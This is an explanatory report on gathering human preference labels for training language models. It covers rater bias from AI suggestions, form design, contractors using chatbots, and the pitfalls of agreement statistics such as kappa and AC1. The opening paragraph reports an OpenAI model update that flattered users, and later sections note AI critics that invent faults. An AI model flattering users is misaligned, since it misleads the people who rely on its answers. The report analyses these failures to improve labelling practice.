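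OpenAI had also tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But that test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to share the bias of the new reward signal. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. We can't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings in this case, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Users may well have read the flattering answers and enjoyed them, in which case reading more carefully would not have changed their labels.

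Dropping user feedback altogether would lose information that is hard to get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied the objections that users write in a conversation, which say much more than a thumb. For a controlled test, they took 500 good answers and had a model insert four kinds of error into each, one at a time, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. One such error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. A larger and a smaller model then revised the faulty answers with and without a simulated user's feedback. The researchers also tried 1,000 real conversations. The table gives the share of problems that the revision fixed:

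| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A model can be expected to do better when someone points out the problem, so the more important result concerns AI judges, which many developers use in place of human raters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the user's problem. A strong AI judge, which could also declare a tie, preferred that revision in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

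The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted errors. Another AI judge assessed whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on the real data (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for inserted errors). Many objections were also matters of taste rather than reports of faults, such as a user wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe. The researchers' filter classed only 47.9% of objections as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. Because the study covers only people who objected, it is not evidence that silence means approval. A developer can use written objections to find faults and still leave outputs that drew no objection unlabelled.

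### What raters see before they answer

An AI suggestion influences people more if they see it before forming an opinion. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews had the most influence when people saw them before the reviews, especially if the summaries were negative. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with or without an AI's proposed labels. People who saw proposals were no faster. On one dataset they took 66 to 91 seconds per item, compared with 54 seconds for people without proposals, partly because they also had to rate the proposals. They felt more confident, and they adopted enough of the AI's labels to change the distribution of labels. AI models scored higher when tested against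 these labels than against labels made independently. Showing raters the same proposals can also inflate agreement between them.

In a judge-first design, raters record their own answer before they see the suggestion. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found the benefit its title describes. It also discusses the risk that people become committed to their first answer and resist good advice.

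*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* includes a condition in which people judged pairs of faces and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. When the advice was wrong, 74.4% of first answers were correct, and people kept 83.9% of those. They switched the rest, which raised the share of wrong answers from 25.6% to 37.6%. When the advice was right, 10.6% of first answers were wrong, and people kept 40.8% of those, so the share of wrong answers fell to 4.3%. On these figures, showing the advice after a first answer improves accuracy if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 34% of cases. Overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice from the start.

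In label collection, the judge-first approach gives the developer an answer that the AI did not influence, a benefit that accuracy figures leave out. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, this first answer lets the developer distinguish a rater who abandoned a correct answer for bad advice from one who was wrong all along. But when the first answer and the advice agree, the developer cannot tell whether the rater would have relied on the AI.

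It also helps to ask raters how confident they are in their first answer. In an exploratory analysis of 206 answers from 27 people who had initially disagreed with an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. Because confident raters change their minds less often, the changes they do make may deserve a second look.

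The language-learning company Duolingo had annotators decide what short sentences imply about the speaker, for example that the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian, before anyone considered the model's output (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026, *WhoSaidIt*). A senior expert then reviewed a selection of the cases where annotator and model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The model's output could therefore reveal an oversight without influencing the annotator's initial label. The paper does not compare these labels with labels from annotators who saw the model's output first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

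The order of the two outputs matters even without a suggestion. Suppose 10% of labels come from raters who always click the left-hand output. If the newer model's output always appears on the left, all of those labels favour the newer model. Randomising the sides means that about half of those labels are wrong, which adds five percentage points to the flip rate but favours neither model. The developer can identify these raters by showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped.

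### What raters believe about the model

Raters may also judge an output by what they think the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car is less skilful than that, it may learn from the label to take the cliff road, where it could drive off the edge.

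To test whether beliefs change labels, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of the car driving safely and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used 46 people per group and included only answers they were extremely confident about. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations.

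Their theory fits robots better than chatbots, since a rater judging a finished answer has no future behavior to imagine. With text, raters' beliefs about the model probably matter more for how carefully they check. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI system. A developer could therefore tell raters which kinds of mistakes the model tends to make, as long as the description is accurate, since exaggerating the defect rate may make raters reject sound outputs.

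### How much work each answer takes

*Bias in the Loop*, the experiment on emissions data, tested the effect of effort directly. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors.

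The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants who rejected a value had to enter the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Each participant's first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. Only the seven tables after the first three counted towards the results, and four of those seven had wrong suggestions.

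Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model with further controls. Because four of the seven suggestions were wrong, accuracy can only have risen if the false rejection rate fell by more than the catch rate. This resembles how raters raise their cut-off for rejecting when faults are rare. In a batch with few faults, accuracy depends almost entirely on how raters treat sound outputs, so a developer who chooses the form with the highest accuracy may choose one that leads raters to miss more faults.

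The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. The quality of the first three suggestions had no lasting effect either. Early experience may matter more over weeks of use than over three tables, but this result does not support the idea that a few obvious errors at the start of a session will keep raters alert.

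The kind of error mattered far more:

| Error in the AI's suggestion | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Mistyped value, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Value taken from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the definition rules | 31% |

The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but participants caught fewer than half of the rule errors. They did even worse on one table where the suggestion was correct but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and 21% got it right. Making rejection easier will not help raters like these, who need training or replacement by someone who knows the subject. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

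*Bias in the Loop* recommends having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create extra work for the person who rejects it. In preference labelling, one rater would mark the faults in an answer and someone else would write a better one. A developer could also ask raters for the same amount of work whether they approve or reject an answer.

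Raters also need a way to say that neither output is better or that they can't judge, because a form that offers only A or B records their guesses as full preferences. Training should treat these two answers differently. A developer can count a tie as half a vote for each output, in which case the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. "Can't tell" gives no information about the two outputs, so the pair should go to another rater.

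Scoring rules can undo the benefit of letting raters say they can't tell. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind that offered raters the answer "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it and counted it as incorrect. That rule is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a developer who used it to decide which raters to keep would encourage them to guess. However, if "can't tell" takes no effort, it may become the easiest answer, so the form should ask raters who choose it what they would need to know.

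Asking raters for written reasons does not guarantee that they checked the output, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had not made. Reasons tied to evidence, such as the sentence in a source that contradicts an output or the result of running a program, are harder to make up, and a reviewer can verify them quickly. This is an inference from Wu's result and is worth testing in a trial that compares the two kinds of reason.

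Controlling how long raters spend on each item is an imprecise way to improve accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, people spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55), and time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for other differences, slower people did catch more errors, but they also rejected more sound suggestions. Jain and colleagues' raters completed 25.2 ratings per hour in the first round and about 13 in a later one, when unassisted raters were more accurate. They also had more practice by then, so the extra time may not explain the improvement. Paying per item rewards speed, and a compulsory minimum wait doesn't ensure that raters read the item. A sensible approach would be to time careful raters in a pilot and pay for that much time whichever answer people give.

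### Who rates, and whether they do the work themselves

In *Bias in the Loop*, the sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more sound suggestions, so recruiting only people who distrust AI would reduce missed errors but increase wrong rejections. Participants who had not taken the attitude survey performed much like those most favourable to AI. They had signed up in the ordinary way, as most paid raters do, so a developer who recruits without asking about attitudes may get a group that misses more errors than necessary. *Bias in the Loop* suggests measuring attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group. It also warns that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may overlook errors in their own evaluations of systems.

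Practice also appears to help. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. The rounds drew on the same pool but not exactly the same people, so some of the rise may be due to which raters returned.

None of these measures help if raters pass the work to a chatbot. Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor said people get caught "all the time". Another admitted to using AI, saying they had needed a boost and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

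Cox also obtained the instructions for reviewers of contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI detection tools, which the instructions call unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly. They should look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion, and judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because that would make its use easier to hide. This secrecy also makes it harder for wrongly accused contractors to defend themselves.

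Most of these signs appear only when a rater writes something. A choice between A and B has no vocabulary or punctuation to examine, so a rater who asks a chatbot which output is better leaves little trace except speed. The developer then records an AI judgement as a human one, with the blind spots that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in AI judges.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. But when only one person labels each pair, no other rater can outvote a bad label. If everyone else is correct, the flip rate is 2.5% when 5% of labels are random, and 5% when those labels always name the worse output. Cox's account relies on a handful of anonymous contractors and leaked documents, and does not show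 how common any of this is.

### Help that leaves the verdict to the rater

Raters turn to AI partly because the work is hard, and a developer can offer approved help instead. Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help are safe. Their raters checked the accuracy of individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while individual raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

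The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on those 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
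| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence alone was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The AI's full output raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Raters over-relied on this output despite several on-screen warnings that the AI could be mistaken. When raters shown the evidence handled the sentences the AI was unsure of and the AI handled the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

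In the final round, showing raters evidence no longer made them more accurate than unassisted raters, who by then had more practice. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate overall. A developer who introduces an assistant should keep some raters working without it to find out when it stops helping.

People still over-rely on a model when it offers two candidate answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped on some tasks, including a 25-point gain on reading comprehension,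 but did not help people spot deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts dealt with what a conversation was about, not with whether the AI was being deceptive.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. Reading arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Extra checking can make people more confident in a wrong answer they have accepted if they search mainly for support.

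AI critiques, which list possible faults in an output, push raters towards rejecting it. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes such critiques. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A critic that reports more problems finds more real ones but also makes up more false ones. Raters who trust such a critic may catch more defects and also reject more sound outputs, so a developer needs to measure both rates. Asking the critic to point to a specific passage or a failing test would let raters dismiss invented faults more quickly.

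### A specification for one comparison

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice they must give before moving out. Clause 14 of the lease requires two months. One output answers "two months" in a single sentence. The other is longer and friendlier, includes tips for moving, and says one month. The developer wants raters to put correctness first and clarity second. The task could run as follows:

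| Stage | What the rater does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reads the standard and a note that the model sometimes misreads dates and exceptions | Takes the note from known errors and updates it for each model |
| Reading | Reads the question, the lease and both outputs | Randomises left and right, and hides model names and any suggested verdict |
| First answer | Chooses "much better" or "slightly better" for either output, "equal" or "can't tell", and gives a confidence from 1 to 5 | Stores the answer so that nobody can overwrite it |
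| Evidence | Selects the passage in the lease that supports the answer, or says what is missing | Asks for this after every answer, so that none is quicker |
| Acceptability | On a new screen, says whether each output is acceptable by itself | Records two accept/reject labels separately from the comparison |
| Help | Sees the lease passages that mention notice, and may revise the answer by citing one | Shows no AI verdict, and stores the revised answer beside the first |
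| Correction | Does nothing further | Sends unacceptable outputs to a different person to rewrite |
| Payment | Receives the same fee for any answer | Sets the fee from the time that careful raters needed in a pilot |

A rater might first rate the longer output slightly better and cite a sentence about the one-month deadline for returning the deposit. When the help stage displays clause 14, the rater switches to rating the short output "much better" and cites the clause. The developer trains on the revised comparison because the cited passage supports it, and keeps the first answer as a record of what the rater missed without help. If a revision cites no relevant passage, it goes to a second rater who hasn't seen either of the first rater's answers.

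If both outputs had said one month, the rater could have called them equal and marked both as unacceptable. A comparison alone would have hidden the shared mistake. If the rater had chosen "can't tell" because two clauses seemed to conflict, the pair would have gone to someone who knows tenancy law and stayed out of the training data until that person answered. The developer can also mix in a few pairs with errors added on purpose, which look like any other pair to the rater and go through the same stages.

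## Measuring agreement between raters

When two people label the same items independently, a developer can see how often each accepts and where they differ. Agreement statistics summarize this comparison in one number, which projects often publish as evidence that their labels are good. But when raters accept nearly everything, the standard statistics can lead to almost opposite conclusions about the same labels.

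### One table and six statistics

Take 100 outputs that two raters each accept or reject:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 91 | 4 |
| First rater rejects | 4 | 1 |

Raw agreement, before any correction for chance, is 92%.

Cohen's kappa makes that correction. Each rater accepts 95 outputs and rejects 5. If they handed out those labels at random, they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the outputs and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 9.5 points that the real raters achieved:

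kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs who agree. If two of three raters accept an output and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. The observed agreement is the average of these scores, and the expected agreement is calculated from all raters' pooled labels. In the two-rater example, both raters accept equally often, so pooling doesn't change the expected agreement and Fleiss' kappa is also 0.16.

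Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The table contains 200 labels, 190 of them acceptances. The raters differed on 8% of items, and two labels drawn at random from the 200 differ 9.55% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 8/9.55 = 0.16.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula. For K categories, where π is the share of all labels that fall in a category,

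expected agreement = (sum of π(1 − π) over all categories) / (K − 1).

In the example, chance agreement under AC1 is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91.

Finally, a developer can compute agreement separately for each label. Agreement on acceptances is 2 × 91 / (2 × 91 + 8) = 96%. Agreement on rejections is 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 8) = 20%, so when one rater rejects an output, the other also rejects it one time in five.

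| Statistic | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | Any labels, but only beside a figure for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | Two raters who labelled the same items |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.16 | Several raters, who may change from item to item, with the same number of labels on each |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 | Any number of raters, missing labels, ordered scales |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | Two or more raters and unordered labels (a variant, AC2, handles ordered ones) |
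| Agreement on rejections | 20% | Accept/reject labels where rejections are rare |

### Why the statistics diverge

All of these figures describe the same eight disagreements, but kappa and AC1 divide them by different estimates of how many would occur by chance. Kappa equals 1 − 8/9.5 and AC1 equals 1 − 8/90.5. With two labels, the chance agreement in AC1 equals the chance disagreement in kappa (9.5 here). As raters accept more outputs, kappa's divisor shrinks towards zero and AC1's grows towards 100, so the same few disagreements produce a low kappa and a high AC1.

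A small divisor also makes kappa unstable. If the raters had disagreed on the one output they both rejected, kappa would be −0.05. If they had both rejected one of the outputs they both accepted, kappa would be 0.29. The usual 95% confidence interval for the original table runs from about −0.2 to 0.5.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real table much like this one, from eye examinations in which two examiners judged whether 60 dogs were fit to breed. For the left eyes, both examiners said "yes" 52 times and "no" once, and they disagreed seven times. Overall agreement was 88%, agreement on "no" was 22%, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the counts so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, keeping the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

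Higher raw agreement can come with a far lower kappa. *PairPref* (2026) tests when AI models should use what they remember about a person's preferences. Its two annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements about whether a preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. In another check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%, but kappa was exactly 0. On a third question, both said yes all 400 times, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

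Kappa can therefore fall when a model improves, even if the raters do not change. If two raters each catch 80% of defective outputs, wrongly reject 1% of sound ones, and make mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.71 and their AC1 is 0.89 at a defect rate of 20%. At a defect rate of 1%, kappa drops to 0.35 and AC1 rises to 0.98, although the raters' error rates have not changed. Agreement on rejections also drops, from 76% to 36%, because a larger share of rejections are false alarms when defects are rare.

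### Which statistic to trust

Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from the frequencies of all the labels, including those that raters gave for good reasons. If 95% of outputs are sound and careful raters accept them, kappa counts most of their agreement as chance. AC1 assumes that only some labels are guesses, and its expected agreement never exceeds 50%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that when two raters agree on many items but only on one of the two labels, kappa can be negative while AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

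That behavior is a serious drawback when raters may not be reading the outputs. Two raters who each reject 5% of outputs at random, without reading any, will have an AC1 of about 0.90 and a kappa of about 0. Two raters who accept everything will have an AC1 of 1. AC1 measures how likely another rater is to give the same label, which is high when nearly every label is "accept", whether or not anyone reads the outputs. Kappa comes closer to measuring whether raters reject the same outputs. *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons*, an early paper in language technology, describes kappa as a measure of how far agreement can be distinguished from chance, not of how high it is.

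When raters accept most outputs, a high AC1 is not evidence that they checked them. A low kappa means the labels contain little evidence that the raters can pick out the same faults. It doesn't prove that the raters were careless, since careful raters also get a low kappa when faults are rare.

Verbal grades make the dispute worse. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that the scale does not apply to AC1. Someone who applied it to AC1 anyway could call the agreement in the example either "slight" or "almost perfect", depending on which statistic they chose.

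A 2026 paper on legal reward models shows why it helps to publish the expected agreement as well. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four AI judges, not people, assess answers to questions about criminal law. The judges marked 1,139 answers on three qualities:

| | Expected agreement | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
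| Faithfulness: do the supplied passages support the answer? | 74.7% | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correctness: does it match the reference answer? | 74.7% | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Completeness: does it include the essential conditions? | 69.4% | 91.5% | 0.722 |

Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa for faithfulness to the high share of answers labelled fully supported (86%), which raises expected agreement. This partly explains the low kappa, but expected agreement is the same for correctness, where kappa is twice as high. The difference between the two kappas comes entirely from judges disagreeing more often about faithfulness (15.7% of comparisons between judges) than about correctness (5.8%).

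The paper also reports that 91.7% of the final preference pairs kept the same direction when the researchers rebuilt them from the other judges' labels. Most pairs were easy, because in 957 of the 1,220 the preference depended on whether a model had answered or declined to answer. Of those, 99.8% kept their direction, compared with only about 62% of the other 263, by subtraction. Only 15 pairs reversed, so most of the rest became ties or dropped out. An overall figure can hide poor agreement on the minority of cases that require judgement, just as raw agreement hides poor agreement on rejections.

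*CompOrca* (2026) found the same pattern when one AI judge checked the same training data five times for answers that didn't follow instructions. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of rows, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.68. But each pass flagged only about 3% of the rows, and more than half of the flags from any single pass were missing from at least one other pass. A second AI judge, given rows that the first had flagged all five times, agreed on only 19.5% of them.

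The table of counts is the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate any statistic from it. A developer should also give raw agreement, kappa or alpha with a confidence interval, and agreement on rejections with the number of items used to calculate it. In the example, only nine of the 100 outputs received any rejection. At that rate, a developer who wants 100 such outputs needs two labels on each of about 1,100 outputs. Readers also need to know whether raters saw a suggestion and whether the developer removed any labels before calculating agreement, because both can raise it a great deal.

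### Agreement that comes from a shared suggestion

In the main part of their labelling experiment with 410 people, Schroeder and colleagues had groups of five choose from 20 themes for each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination. Some groups worked unaided and others saw themes proposed by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers then checked how many of GPT-4's proposed labels the group had also chosen:

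| People who had to choose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. The highest figure for all five people, 38%, came from using forms with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

The paper describes the rise from 8% to 38% in two ways, once as overlap with GPT-4 and once as full agreement among the five annotators. According to the appendix, 38% is the share of GPT-4's proposed labels that all five annotators also chose, calculated for each excerpt and then averaged. It is not the share of excerpts on which the five agreed, which would also have to account for labels that GPT-4 never proposed and labels that everyone left out.

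Suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided people and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the answer key changed. One theme, basing a decision about vaccination on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19.

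Annotators failed about 12% of simple comprehension checks, and GPT-4's suggestions made no significant difference to that rate, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Some of the suggestions may have included themes that unaided annotators had missed. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because it had no expert labels and the unaided annotators did not agree strongly with each other.

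Even if the suggestions helped, labels from five people who saw the same suggestion are not independent. Majority voting removes mistakes that people make separately, but it reinforces a wrong suggestion that most of them would accept. If each person would accept a wrong suggestion with a probability of 80%, but would choose that label unprompted with a probability of only 20%, a majority of five picks the wrong label about 6% of the time without the suggestion and 94% of the time with it.

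### Agreement in preference datasets

Early RLHF projects reported agreement of around 70%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project that trained models on comparisons of summaries, raters agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. OpenAI's researchers, who had set the task, agreed among themselves about as often (73%). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced its training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of 60–75% for earlier work, including the dataset of helpful and harmless answers that Anthropic released in 2022.

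These percentages are not directly comparable to the 92% in the accept/reject example. When each output is equally likely to be the better one, two raters who guess agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

NVIDIA's recent datasets appear to have far higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, with at least 0.85 in every subject area. Three to five people judged each pair, but the researchers kept only the three judgements closest to each other, then dropped any pair on which those three differed widely. They credit the high figure to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

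Filtering raised kappa substantially in the previous version of the dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.49 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.84 when the researchers kept the three closest judgements and removed the most disputed tenth of the pairs, and to 0.88 when they removed pairs whose average was a tie. Such filtering can be a sensible way to prepare training data, but the resulting kappa is useless as a measure of how well people agree. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three closest answers always gives perfect agreement.

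Filtering can also distort later checks on the data. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, took HelpSteer3 pairs on which all but one of the raters preferred the same output and checked whether the remaining rater agreed. That rater agreed 96% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger. But the number of judgements per pair suggests that the released data contain only the three judgements closest to each other. If so, the remaining rater's judgement was included partly because it agreed with the others.

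The kappa in both NVIDIA datasets is also weighted by the square of the distance between ratings, so large disagreements count for more. On a scale from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), a rater who says A is slightly better and one who says B is slightly better are two points apart, so their disagreement counts at most a ninth as much as one between the ends of the scale. Yet they have picked different winners, and the standard Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner. A developer who trains on winners should report how often raters pick the same winner.

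In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six raters compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Agreement was moderate when ties were included, with an alpha of 0.47 after the researchers excluded the rater who agreed least with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both raters picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

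*SocialArena* (2026) reports that three raters choosing among four labels were unanimous on 39% of items, over six times the 6.25% expected if they had guessed. This is equivalent to 57% agreement between any two raters. The comparison with guessing is generous because it assumes that guessers use all four labels equally often. If they chose labels A and B 45% of the time each, they would be unanimous on 18% of items. With accept/reject labels and a 95% acceptance rate, three people labelling at random would be unanimous on 86% of items.

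In a study by Jin and colleagues, AI raters agreed with each other more than human raters did. Three doctoral students and six AI models compared 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. The students agreed with one another on 77–80% of pairs, while the models usually agreed with one another on more than 90%. Because models and students also agreed on 74–90% of pairs, Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. However, models trained on similar data may share the same errors, so their higher agreement does not show that they are more accurate.

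### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Two people can read the same pair of outputs carefully and prefer different ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements in two datasets with every rater's judgement. Raters clearly differed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and weighted kappa was only 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. In one example, someone had asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and raters disagreed over whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better. In another, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other behaved like one, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

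Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements had to do with things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Length played a part in about 40%, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

The 75% figure probably overstates how much disagreement reflects stable preferences. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the outputs afterwards, and almost any two answers differ in length or format, including pairs on which all raters agree. They could therefore attribute a disagreement to style even if a rater had clicked at random.

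Agreement statistics cannot show whether raters disagree because they made mistakes or because they have different preferences. If each rater has an independent 16% chance of choosing the wrong output, two raters will agree on 73% of pairs. They will agree at the same rate if every rater is careful but 16% of people prefer the less popular output in each pair. The minority labels are wrong in the first case, and collecting more votes will correct them. In the second case, those labels accurately record what the raters prefer.

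Asking the same raters again helps distinguish differences in taste from mistakes, because a settled preference should persist and a slip usually won't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response much better chose the same one three days later 74% of the time. For "slightly better" the figure was 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so many of those labels recorded hardly any preference. The sample was small, but any developer can run the same test. Raters who agree with their own earlier answers much more than with each other probably have different tastes, but if they contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, the labels are mostly noise. Developers can also test clearer instructions; if telling raters how much length should matter removes the disagreement, the original instructions caused it.

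Very high agreement is also suspicious because people's tastes differ. People who compare outputs for style or tone seldom agree on much more than 80% of pairs. If they agree on 97% of a batch, the pairs may be unusually easy, but the batch may also have been filtered, or the raters may have seen the same suggestion or used a rule of thumb such as picking the longer answer.

### When rising agreement is a warning

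If raters agree more often while also accepting more outputs and spending less time on each one, they may have stopped checking. Project managers, however, tend to welcome rising agreement as a sign that raters have learned the task.

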